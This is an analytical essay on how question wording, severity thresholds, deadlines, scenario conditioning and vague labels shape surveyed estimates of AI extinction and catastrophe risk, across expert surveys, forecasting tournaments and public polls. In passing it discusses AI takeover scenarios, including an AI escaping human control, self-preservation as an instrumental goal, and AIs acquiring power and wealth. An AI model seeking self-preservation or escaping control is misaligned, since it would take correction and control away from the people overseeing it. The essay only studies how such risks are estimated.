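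The format that asks for years presupposes that the event will eventually happen. Respondents who disagreed had to write something like "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. Asking for years may nudge people towards earlier dates, but nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally, which produces a forecast of 24 years, though few respondents may actually hold that view.

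Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, half of the people asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were almost the same as the other half's (p = 0.56).

Answers to the direct extinction questions look stable compared with the forecast dates. The highest mean is about 1.3 times the lowest, whereas the forecast for occupations is 93 years away and the one for tasks is 24. But the extinction questions share most of their words and all come at the end of the survey, so comparing them is a much easier test of stability. A harder test would vary the questions that come before them, and the existing data may already allow this. About half of the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, including misinformation and inequality, before any question had mentioned extinction. The anonymized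 answers are public, so anyone could check whether these people later gave different probabilities of extinction than the other respondents did.

The dates could also affect the answers directly. For a respondent who has just been thinking about occupations and expects full automation around 2116, only about half of that probability falls within the next 100 years, and little time would remain for a disaster to follow. A respondent who has been thinking about tasks and expects automation around 2047 has most of the century left for one to occur. So the order of the questions could change answers to the 100-year question even if nobody's view of the danger had changed.

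### Who answered

Critics have objected to the sample as well as the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view, because researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about the future of AI.

The organizers tried to prevent this. Their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. In a pilot, people offered $50 replied at a much higher rate than people offered nothing, so the organizers then offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked, 15% took part. About 95% of participants reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so very few can have quit the survey in protest at the extinction questions.

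They also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to take part as the average invitee, women were 66% as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so the lower response rate in Asia would have made the survey's overall estimate slightly too low.

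Demographic checks can't rule out differences of opinion between researchers of the same age, sex and employer. A reader of *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its warnings about AI, had attracted sympathetic respondents. The reply was that there were probably no data on this. AI Impacts later explained that the 2022 invitations had carried different combinations of logos, all of which drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders, though this wasn't a careful experiment.

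Its best argument concerns the people who had hardly thought about the subject. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Enthusiasts can't have produced the headline figure if it stays the same without them. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot had a median of 9%. (The preprint also states that 71% of this more thoughtful group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That can't be right if the group's median for the same outcome was 5%, as another table in the preprint has it.)

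This argument addresses bias from worried people who were eager to reply, but not from sceptics who refused to. Because 85% of invitees did not respond, a fairly small difference between them and the respondents would matter. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for all invitees would be below 5%.

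It is hard to say how many sceptics refused. In 2024 the organizers gave people a link for explaining why they had declined. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts thinks that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals, and probably fewer. Even if the share was 10% and all of these people would have answered below 5%, about 53% of all invitees would answer 5% or more, and the median would still be 5%, provided the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The median would be lower if less worried people had a general tendency to ignore the email.

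### What respondents know about the subject

Most AI researchers don't study catastrophic risk, and many of the experts Field surveyed were unfamiliar with its vocabulary. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The unfamiliarity extended beyond safety research, since 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning.

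If support theory explains the gap between answers to the loss-of-control question and the one about "future AI advances", the gap should be widest among people who have thought least about the subject. They have to rely on the question's wording, whereas researchers who know the arguments can supply a mechanism themselves and may gain little from a wording that names one. ESPAI recorded how much thought respondents had given the subject, so its data could also settle this.

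Knowledge and concern are correlated in both surveys, but neither survey shows which causes the other. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to look them up.

Field's respondents rated their agreement with statements, and such ratings also depend on wording. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a real danger, but a survey with only one of these statements would have given a very different impression of the field.

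In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who surveyed over 4,000 researchers, object to asking for predictions at all because they argue that doing so masks uncertainty and the diversity of views. A median reported alone certainly does, but the five-outcome question hides less, since it shows that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad future. The larger sample is not necessarily better, because O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey.

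*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster, but ESPAI had asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Researchers' support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. They can favour one for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or misinformation. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% may think that enough to justify a slowdown, while another who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they expect it to fail.

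## How bad and by when: severity thresholds and dates

ESPAI's different wordings changed the mean estimate of extinction risk by a few percentage points. Changing the death toll or deadline in the question can change an estimate by a factor of thousands. Most of that change reflects a real difference in likelihood, because a larger disaster, or one by an earlier date, is less likely.

In the XPT, the same people gave estimates for two severities and three dates. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for events caused by AI:

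| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' highest figure, 2.13%, is about 21,000 times their lowest, one in a million, so anyone can make them sound worried or relaxed by choosing which figure to quote.

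The superforecasters considered a catastrophe by 2100 to be 5.6 times as likely as extinction, and the experts considered it four times as likely. Extinction would probably involve a catastrophe first, so the superforecasters seem to expect a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone about 18% of the time, and the experts about 25% of the time.

The longer period explains only part of the increase over time. The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, so the first column covers about eight years. Spreading the superforecasters' risk of catastrophe evenly over each period gives about 0.001% a year until 2030, 0.036% a year from then until 2050, and 0.028% a year for the rest of the century. They evidently expected AI to become much more dangerous after 2030. Scaling their 2100 figure down to eight years would give 0.22% by 2030, 22 times their actual answer. The ratio between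 the groups' estimates also depends on the date. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times as high.

Changing the severity threshold can reverse the ranking of two risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). By contrast, AI's share of the total risk hardly changed when the college graduates switched from percentages to odds.

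Raising the severity threshold lowers some groups' estimates more than others. Hadshar lists forecasts for 2100 from the public platform Metaculus, which put an AI catastrophe at 3.99% and extinction at 1.9%, about half that. An older survey by Sandberg and Bostrom produced 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for extinction. Its respondents may have thought that such an AI would kill either everyone or hardly anyone, or they may have chosen 5% for both because it was a convenient round number.

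### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

LEAP's ninth wave, in mid-2026, covered a much wider range of severity. Its mildest question about AI disasters concerned an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But superforecasters were less worried than experts in every row of the XPT table, so their scepticism about AI risk may apply only to the worst outcomes.

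The death threshold is much lower than the damage threshold. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, which is 1/200 of the damage threshold. A single airliner crash would qualify if AI caused it. The forecasters most often expected a qualifying event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

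Experts and superforecasters also gave a 25% chance that the event happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035, assuming it happens at all. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance that it happens at all gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

For a catastrophe, LEAP uses the same threshold as the XPT. The experts' medians were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
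|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 62% estimate for the smaller event by 2050 is 12 times the estimate for a catastrophe under rapid progress and 62 times the estimate under slow progress. The minimum death toll for a catastrophe is about 16 million times that of the smaller event. In their written comments, forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, and some expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt protective laws. If they are right, the likelihood of smaller disasters is one reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

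### Forecasts that assume a scenario

None of the six catastrophe figures in LEAP's table is an overall estimate, since each assumes a particular pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A moderate scenario lies in between. To get an overall estimate, a forecaster has to weight the estimate for each scenario by the probability of that scenario:

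P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

Suppose the figure for moderate progress were 5% by 2100. Someone who gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would estimate the overall risk at 4.5%. Someone who gives them 20%, 30% and 50% would estimate it at 6.9%. Both people assume the same risk within each scenario, so their totals differ only because they disagree about how likely each scenario is. A headline reporting that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe this century would be accurate only if the experts were certain of rapid progress.

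The formula also has no term for near-stagnation, which *A major flaw* complains that LEAP's scenarios leave out.

The choice of scenario matters most for the nearest date. The rapid-progress scenario multiplies the experts' estimate by 12.5 for 2030 but only by five for 2050 and 2100. One likely reason is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave later progress open. A respondent who assumes slow progress until 2030 can still expect very powerful AI in the 2040s, so the slow-progress estimate for 2100 includes some of the danger from advanced AI.

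The comparison also does not show how much risk rapid progress would add by itself. The institute says its scenarios only partly identify this. A world with rapid progress by 2030 would probably differ in other ways, such as having governments that chose not to restrict AI, and those differences could account for some of the extra risk.

Still, the conditional figures allow a comparison between LEAP and the XPT. If the moderate figure for 2100 lies between the other two, the LEAP experts' overall estimate must be between 2% and 10%, however they weight the scenarios. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same severity by the same date. The difference must come from something other than severity, date or scenario weights, such as the choice of experts, the procedure, or what people learned between 2022 and 2026.

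Another conditional forecast shows how easily the event can change along with the assumption. After the XPT, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar's post attributes the increase to the assumption about AGI.

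But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the new one was about "human extinction" and didn't name a cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, the same as the new figures. The match could be a coincidence, since the groups that answered were not identical, but it could also mean that much of the increase came from dropping AI from the question. When the organizers moved the date to 2200, the median rose from 1% to 3% among superforecasters and from 6% to 7% among experts.

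### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe

A different panel gave much higher figures in late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

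The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November, they saw the group's ratings and anonymous comments from the previous round, and their earlier answers were already filled in. They rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

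For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The scale defined every level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to slight irregularities |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
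| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, participants had to use the highest severity level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A financial loss of $100 billion or a "total surveillance state" therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

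Saeri and colleagues point out that their threshold of a million deaths is lower than the XPT's, which was about 800 million. The financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still, equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life.

Losses may also add up over the five years, because the question asks about harm from a risk and doesn't require a single event. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI would cause only part of it. One Delphi participant doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The organizers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. This left a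 gap in the scale, so a participant who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic".

The 21.5% figure is also conditional on business as usual, in which organizations and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. In the study's other scenario, they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, and the averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fall to 12%. The organizers kept the description of these measures short to avoid anchoring the experts, who may therefore have imagined different policies. Someone who shared the panel's averages and considered the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%.

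Press coverage lost some of these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five risk that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". It gives the full definition, including the $100 billion alternative, only further down. Six weeks later, Scribner used a chart of the same figures in the article on how AI could kill everyone. That article explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. But a Delphi participant could have given 21.5% while expecting no deaths.

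### How much of the gap the definition explains

The Delphi average of 21.5% is about 22 times the LEAP experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, and about 270 times their figure under slow progress. LEAP's question about smaller events shows roughly how much of this gap comes from the definition. A single event that kills a million people or does $100 billion in damage would also meet LEAP's lower threshold, and the experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of meeting that threshold by 2031. Changing only the definition therefore brings the LEAP estimate most of the way to 21.5%.

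LEAP respondents could coherently have given at most 16% to an event that met the Delphi thresholds for deaths or money. Many of the events they had in mind might kill 50 people and cost far less than $100 billion. If only a third of the 16% belongs to events that meet the Delphi thresholds, the comparable LEAP figure is about 5%. Under rapid progress, the difference in definitions would then explain a factor of five, and a factor of four would remain.

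Some of the remaining gap is also due to the definition, since the Delphi scale includes harms such as lost privacy and democratic collapse that LEAP's question leaves out. But the Delphi estimate of 21.5% is for only one of 24 risks, whereas LEAP asked about AI as a whole. If the 18 risks with averages of at least 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and some categories overlap. Even so, the chance of a catastrophe from any of the 24 risks can't be lower than the chance from one of them alone, so a fair comparison would probably widen the gap.

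Much of the gap between the Delphi and LEAP figures may come from how each pools its answers, since the Delphi figures are means and LEAP reports medians. In ESPAI's main extinction question, the mean was more than three times the median. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%. The Delphi study's data are public, so readers can check the actual median.

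The answer form is another possible cause. An equal split among five levels gives each 20%, close to the averages for the two highest risks. In the simple model of partition dependence, a pull towards 20% can't raise an average above 20%, so it doesn't explain those two figures. It could explain why the lowest estimates aren't lower. Even with pragmatic measures, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, although they include exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups. If respondents gave an equal split a quarter of the weight in their answers, someone who thought a catastrophe impossible would still answer 5%.

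The makeup of the panel probably affects the estimates too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are risk specialists without a forecasting record, that worried experts may have been more eager to take part, and that people may be especially worried about their own field. The feedback between rounds could also have raised or lowered the averages. Researchers could separate these effects from that of the definition by giving half of LEAP's panel the Delphi question and asking half of a Delphi panel about the death of a tenth of humanity.

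What counts as harm from AI is also unclear. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary of the Delphi study by one of its organizers, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might merely have become associated with the risks, because people were using it for practically everything, without having increased them.

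LEAP's answers give some evidence, at least for its own panel, against the idea that experts are only blaming AI for disasters that would have happened anyway. Under rapid progress, the experts' median by 2100 was 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% under slow progress. A person who gave 2% to an AI catastrophe under slow progress, and considered this 30% of the total, would put the total at about 7%. Moving from these figures to the rapid-progress medians adds eight percentage points to both the AI risk and the total. If experts were only shifting blame to AI, the total would stay the same. Some of the experts argued, however, that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

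### Disasters that death counts miss

A threshold based on deaths leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe's immediate severity from its effect on humanity's long-term potential. It considers three permanent outcomes: biological extinction, the loss of the capacity to sustain civilization, and the loss of meaningful human agency. A catastrophe could lead to any of them, but people could also lose their agency through gradual changes in institutions. If C is the catastrophe and E is any of the permanent outcomes, then

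P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C) + P(E without C)

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, thinks one in five catastrophes would lead to a permanent outcome, and gives a permanent outcome without a catastrophe a 12% chance. Their total for permanent outcomes is 14%, but a survey that asked only about mass death would record 10%. A forecast for permanent disempowerment could therefore be higher than the forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction, though one reader of the XPT results assumed it would fall between them.

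The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the XPT that brought together people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The median probabilities of such a catastrophe by 2100 were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the gap between the groups narrowed from about 170-fold to 32-fold.

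One critic thought the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from an AI takeover. The critic expected that after a takeover the economy would grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive, so neither GDP nor population would have to fall below the study's limits. AIs might win legal rights, acquire most of the world's wealth by working and trading, and never have a reason to kill anyone. Someone with this view who put the chance of existential catastrophe, as the study defined it, at 5% would put the full chance of existential catastrophe from a takeover at 20%.

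The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for judging whether a dystopia is unrecoverable or whether humanity has lost its long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough. The critic suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people. That question is closer to the critic's concern, but its answer would be much harder to verify than a population figure.

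ESPAI avoids the omission by asking about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but its median answer of 5% doesn't separate the two. LEAP asks a more measurable question about political power, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such a change might be reversible, so it is not the same as permanent disempowerment, but the index will show whether it happened.

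How much a death count misses depends on what people expect a takeover to involve. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin puts 29% on superintelligence leaving nobody or only a tiny fraction of people alive, 8% on its killing between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% on its killing fewer than 1%. Raising the threshold from the deaths of a tenth of humanity to the deaths of nearly everyone would lower Levin's estimate from at most 37% to 29%, a far smaller drop than the 5.6-fold difference in the superforecasters' medians. Levin also expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, so a death count would capture most of the danger Levin sees in a takeover.

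Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It also says that what people do shouldn't depend much on whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing literal extinction. But in a survey about extinction, someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely would answer 2% using the first figure and 18% using the second.

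## Shares of votes reported as probabilities

LEAP's estimates of catastrophe each assume a scenario for AI progress, so an overall estimate also needs a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It didn't ask how likely each scenario was. The average expert forecast that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, gave the 23% and 28% as the chances of rapid and slow progress by 2030.

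A predicted vote share differs from a probability. If everyone expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be close to 100%. Likewise, two experts could both answer that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does.

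### How a belief of 23% becomes an answer of 36%

The main text presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". The questionnaire had asked for the percentage of panellists who would choose "rapid". Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, first noticed the problem, and titotal then explained it in detail.

In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance but doesn't fully trust the panel. This person thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

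0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36%. If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would be 28%. titotal writes that the answer equals the person's real belief only if the panel is certain to be right. It can also do so when the two kinds of error happen to cancel out, as they would here if the 20% were 3%.

The same calculation works for vote shares. If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it otherwise, the expected share is again 36%. The best answer for a forecaster with these beliefs depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which LEAP used according to titotal, it is the expected share, 36%. Under absolute error, it is the median outcome, which is 20% because there is a 77% chance that progress won't be rapid.

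Working backwards shows how little the published 23% reveals. If the average expert answered the question as written, the implied probability of rapid progress depends on how they expected the panel to vote:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
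| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Many respondents probably didn't answer the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were supposed to estimate. The superforecaster David Mathers, who took part, later said he had misread it. If some people gave vote shares and others gave probabilities, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

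### The defence and the correction

The paper defends the question as a form of intersubjective resolution, in which a forecast is scored against a group's later judgement. People may still disagree after 2030 about whether progress was slow or rapid, because no measurement will settle it. A panel vote gives a definite result, so the organizers can reward accurate forecasts.

Karger also argued that the panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's. He imagined an expert who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. That expert's own vote is uninformative, but his forecast of how his peers will vote may still be useful. A commenter on titotal's post added that researchers sometimes ask about other people's views because respondents may answer more honestly than they would about their own.

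titotal thought these points reasonable but replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely, or may think that panellists vote at random. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking which scenario the panel will most often choose and how many panellists will agree with the respondent. The direct question would reveal what the respondent believes, and the organizers could score the others.

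The institute corrected its forum announcement and its report, which now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger argued that the error didn't greatly affect the results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted this but pointed out that only a few of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that people often quote single findings from long reports. The new wording is accurate, but the experts' probabilities for the scenarios are still missing because the survey didn't collect them.

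Bouchard had also objected to the lack of an option for near-stagnation, and the original report made this problem worse by leaving out the words "best matching". The slow scenario can be the best match on the list without being a good match, so the 28% also covers worlds with much less progress than it describes. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas forecasters on the site Metaculus then expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. The institute agreed to add the missing words.

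### Why the error matters for catastrophe

This LEAP question was about AI progress, but a mistake in the scenario probabilities carries over to any estimate of catastrophe that uses them as weights. Weighting LEAP's later forecasts for 2100 by the published vote shares would give an overall risk of 5.3%, if the figure for moderate progress is 5%. If the other two scenarios kept the same proportion to each other, the overall risk would be about 4.2% if the experts' real probability of rapid progress were 4%, and about 6.2% if it were 38%.

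The error would be far larger if researchers asked experts to forecast a panel's vote on whether a catastrophe had happened, because when an event is very unlikely, the forecast mostly reflects how many panelists are expected to say wrongly that it happened. Researchers might be tempted to use such a vote for permanent disempowerment, which is hard to define objectively. Suppose an expert gives disempowerment by 2030 a 0.1% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 5% to say it has happened even if it hasn't. The expected vote share is then 5.1%, about 51 times the expert's probability.

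### Votes on a probability cut-off

Surveys can also turn probabilities into vote shares by asking people whether they agree with a statement such as "the chance of an AI catastrophe is more than 10%". The result is the share of people whose estimates are above the cut-off. This share can change greatly depending on the cut-off.

Suppose 100 experts estimate the risk. Forty say 1%, thirty say 6%, twenty say 15% and ten say 60%. The median is 6% and the mean is 11.2%. A journalist could choose any of these headlines:

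| Headline | Basis |
|---|---|
| Most experts see more than a 5% risk of AI catastrophe | 60% are above 5% |
| Most experts reject a 10% risk of AI catastrophe | 70% are below 10% |
| Nine in ten experts think AI catastrophe is unlikely | 90% are below 50% |
| Experts put the risk of AI catastrophe above 10% on average | The mean is 11.2% |

All four are true, although the second and fourth sound like contradictions.

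The shares above every possible cut-off would together give a complete picture. The median is the point where the share above the cut-off falls to half or less, which is 6% here. The mean is the area under the curve of these shares. Everyone is above any cut-off from 0% up to 1%, 60% are above any cut-off from 1% up to 6%, 30% from 6% up to 15%, and 10% from 15% up to 60%, so the mean in percentage points is

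(1 × 1) + (0.6 × 5) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.1 × 45) = 11.2

A share at a single cut-off gives much less information. If a reader knows only that 30% of a group put the probability of catastrophe above 10%, the group's mean could be anywhere from just over 3% to 37%. It is just over 3% if those 30% are barely above 10% and everyone else says zero, and 37% if they are certain of catastrophe and everyone else says exactly 10%. Individual estimates can have the same limitation. Some prominent researchers have publicly given "more than 10%" as their estimate, which could mean 11% or 90%.

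Shares above a cut-off can also exaggerate small changes in opinion and miss large ones. If the thirty experts at 6% moved to 4%, the share above 5% would halve from 60% to 30%, while the mean would fall only from 11.2% to 10.6%. If instead the ten at 60% moved to 95%, the mean would rise to 14.7%, but none of the shares in the table would change.

The choice between "more than 10%" and "10% or more" also matters, because people favour round numbers. If the twenty experts at 15% had said 10% instead, 10% of the group would agree with "more than 10%" and 30% would agree with "10% or more". ESPAI's published figure of 47% is for researchers who gave 10% or more, so the share who gave more than 10% is smaller if anyone answered exactly 10%.

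These calculations assume that people gave their own estimates before anyone chose a cut-off. A direct vote on "more than 10%" could give a different result, because seeing the 10% first may anchor respondents' estimates. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to vote on a cut-off of 1%, 10% or 50%, then asking everyone for an exact figure.

### What people mean by "likely"

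Public polls usually use words such as "likely" instead of a numerical cut-off. In an October 2025 survey for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% chose "somewhat likely". YouGov reports the combined share as 53% because of rounding. The other options were "not very likely", chosen by 32%, and "not likely at all", chosen by 14%.

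The 53% in the YouGov survey is the share of Americans who called it likely that AI will destroy humanity, not the probability that it will. The survey didn't define "likely", so the result also doesn't show that most Americans consider destruction more likely than not. College graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, even when they answered in percentages. If "likely" meant more than 50% in the YouGov survey, the median American's estimate would be over 25 times as high. The YouGov question was asked later and had no deadline, which may explain some of the gap, but respondents probably also used "likely" loosely.

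Other answers in the survey also make more sense if "somewhat likely" can mean something like 20% or 30%. Only 47% thought AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. 61% called it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it, so at least 24% called both likely. It would be odd to give both a better than even chance, though both could come true if an AI escaped control without being cleverer than people.

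The answer scale may also have helped produce the majority. Between 53% and 64% of respondents rated each of the five predictions likely, including a cure for cancer and the destruction of humanity. The published results for these predictions have no "not sure" category, although 13% chose "not sure" on the previous question. If 13% were also unsure about the destruction of humanity and split evenly between likely and unlikely, excluding them from the "likely" count would lower it from 53% to 46.5% of the sample, less than a majority.

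If all 100 invented experts use "likely" for anything above 50%, 10% of them will call a catastrophe likely. If they use it for anything above 5%, 60% will. If half of the experts at each estimate use the first threshold and half use the second, 35% will. When a poll reports only labels, readers can't tell a more worried public from one that uses "likely" more freely. To find out what respondents mean by a label, pollsters could ask them for a percentage after they choose it.

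### Different questions, similar headlines

"Risk" is even harder to interpret than "likely", because people use it for both the chance of an event and how bad it would be. Most people would call a 1% chance of missing a train a small risk, but they may call a 1% chance of extinction significant. In September 2026 Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate".

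That makes 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. But only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain", so 63% also did not see even a significant risk. The headlines used only the first figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed fairly close to the question, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement about risk as fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further, although someone who calls a risk moderate may not be frightened at all. Landymore also writes that 17% are almost certain that AI "could" wipe everyone out, but a person can be almost certain that something could happen while giving it a 1% chance.

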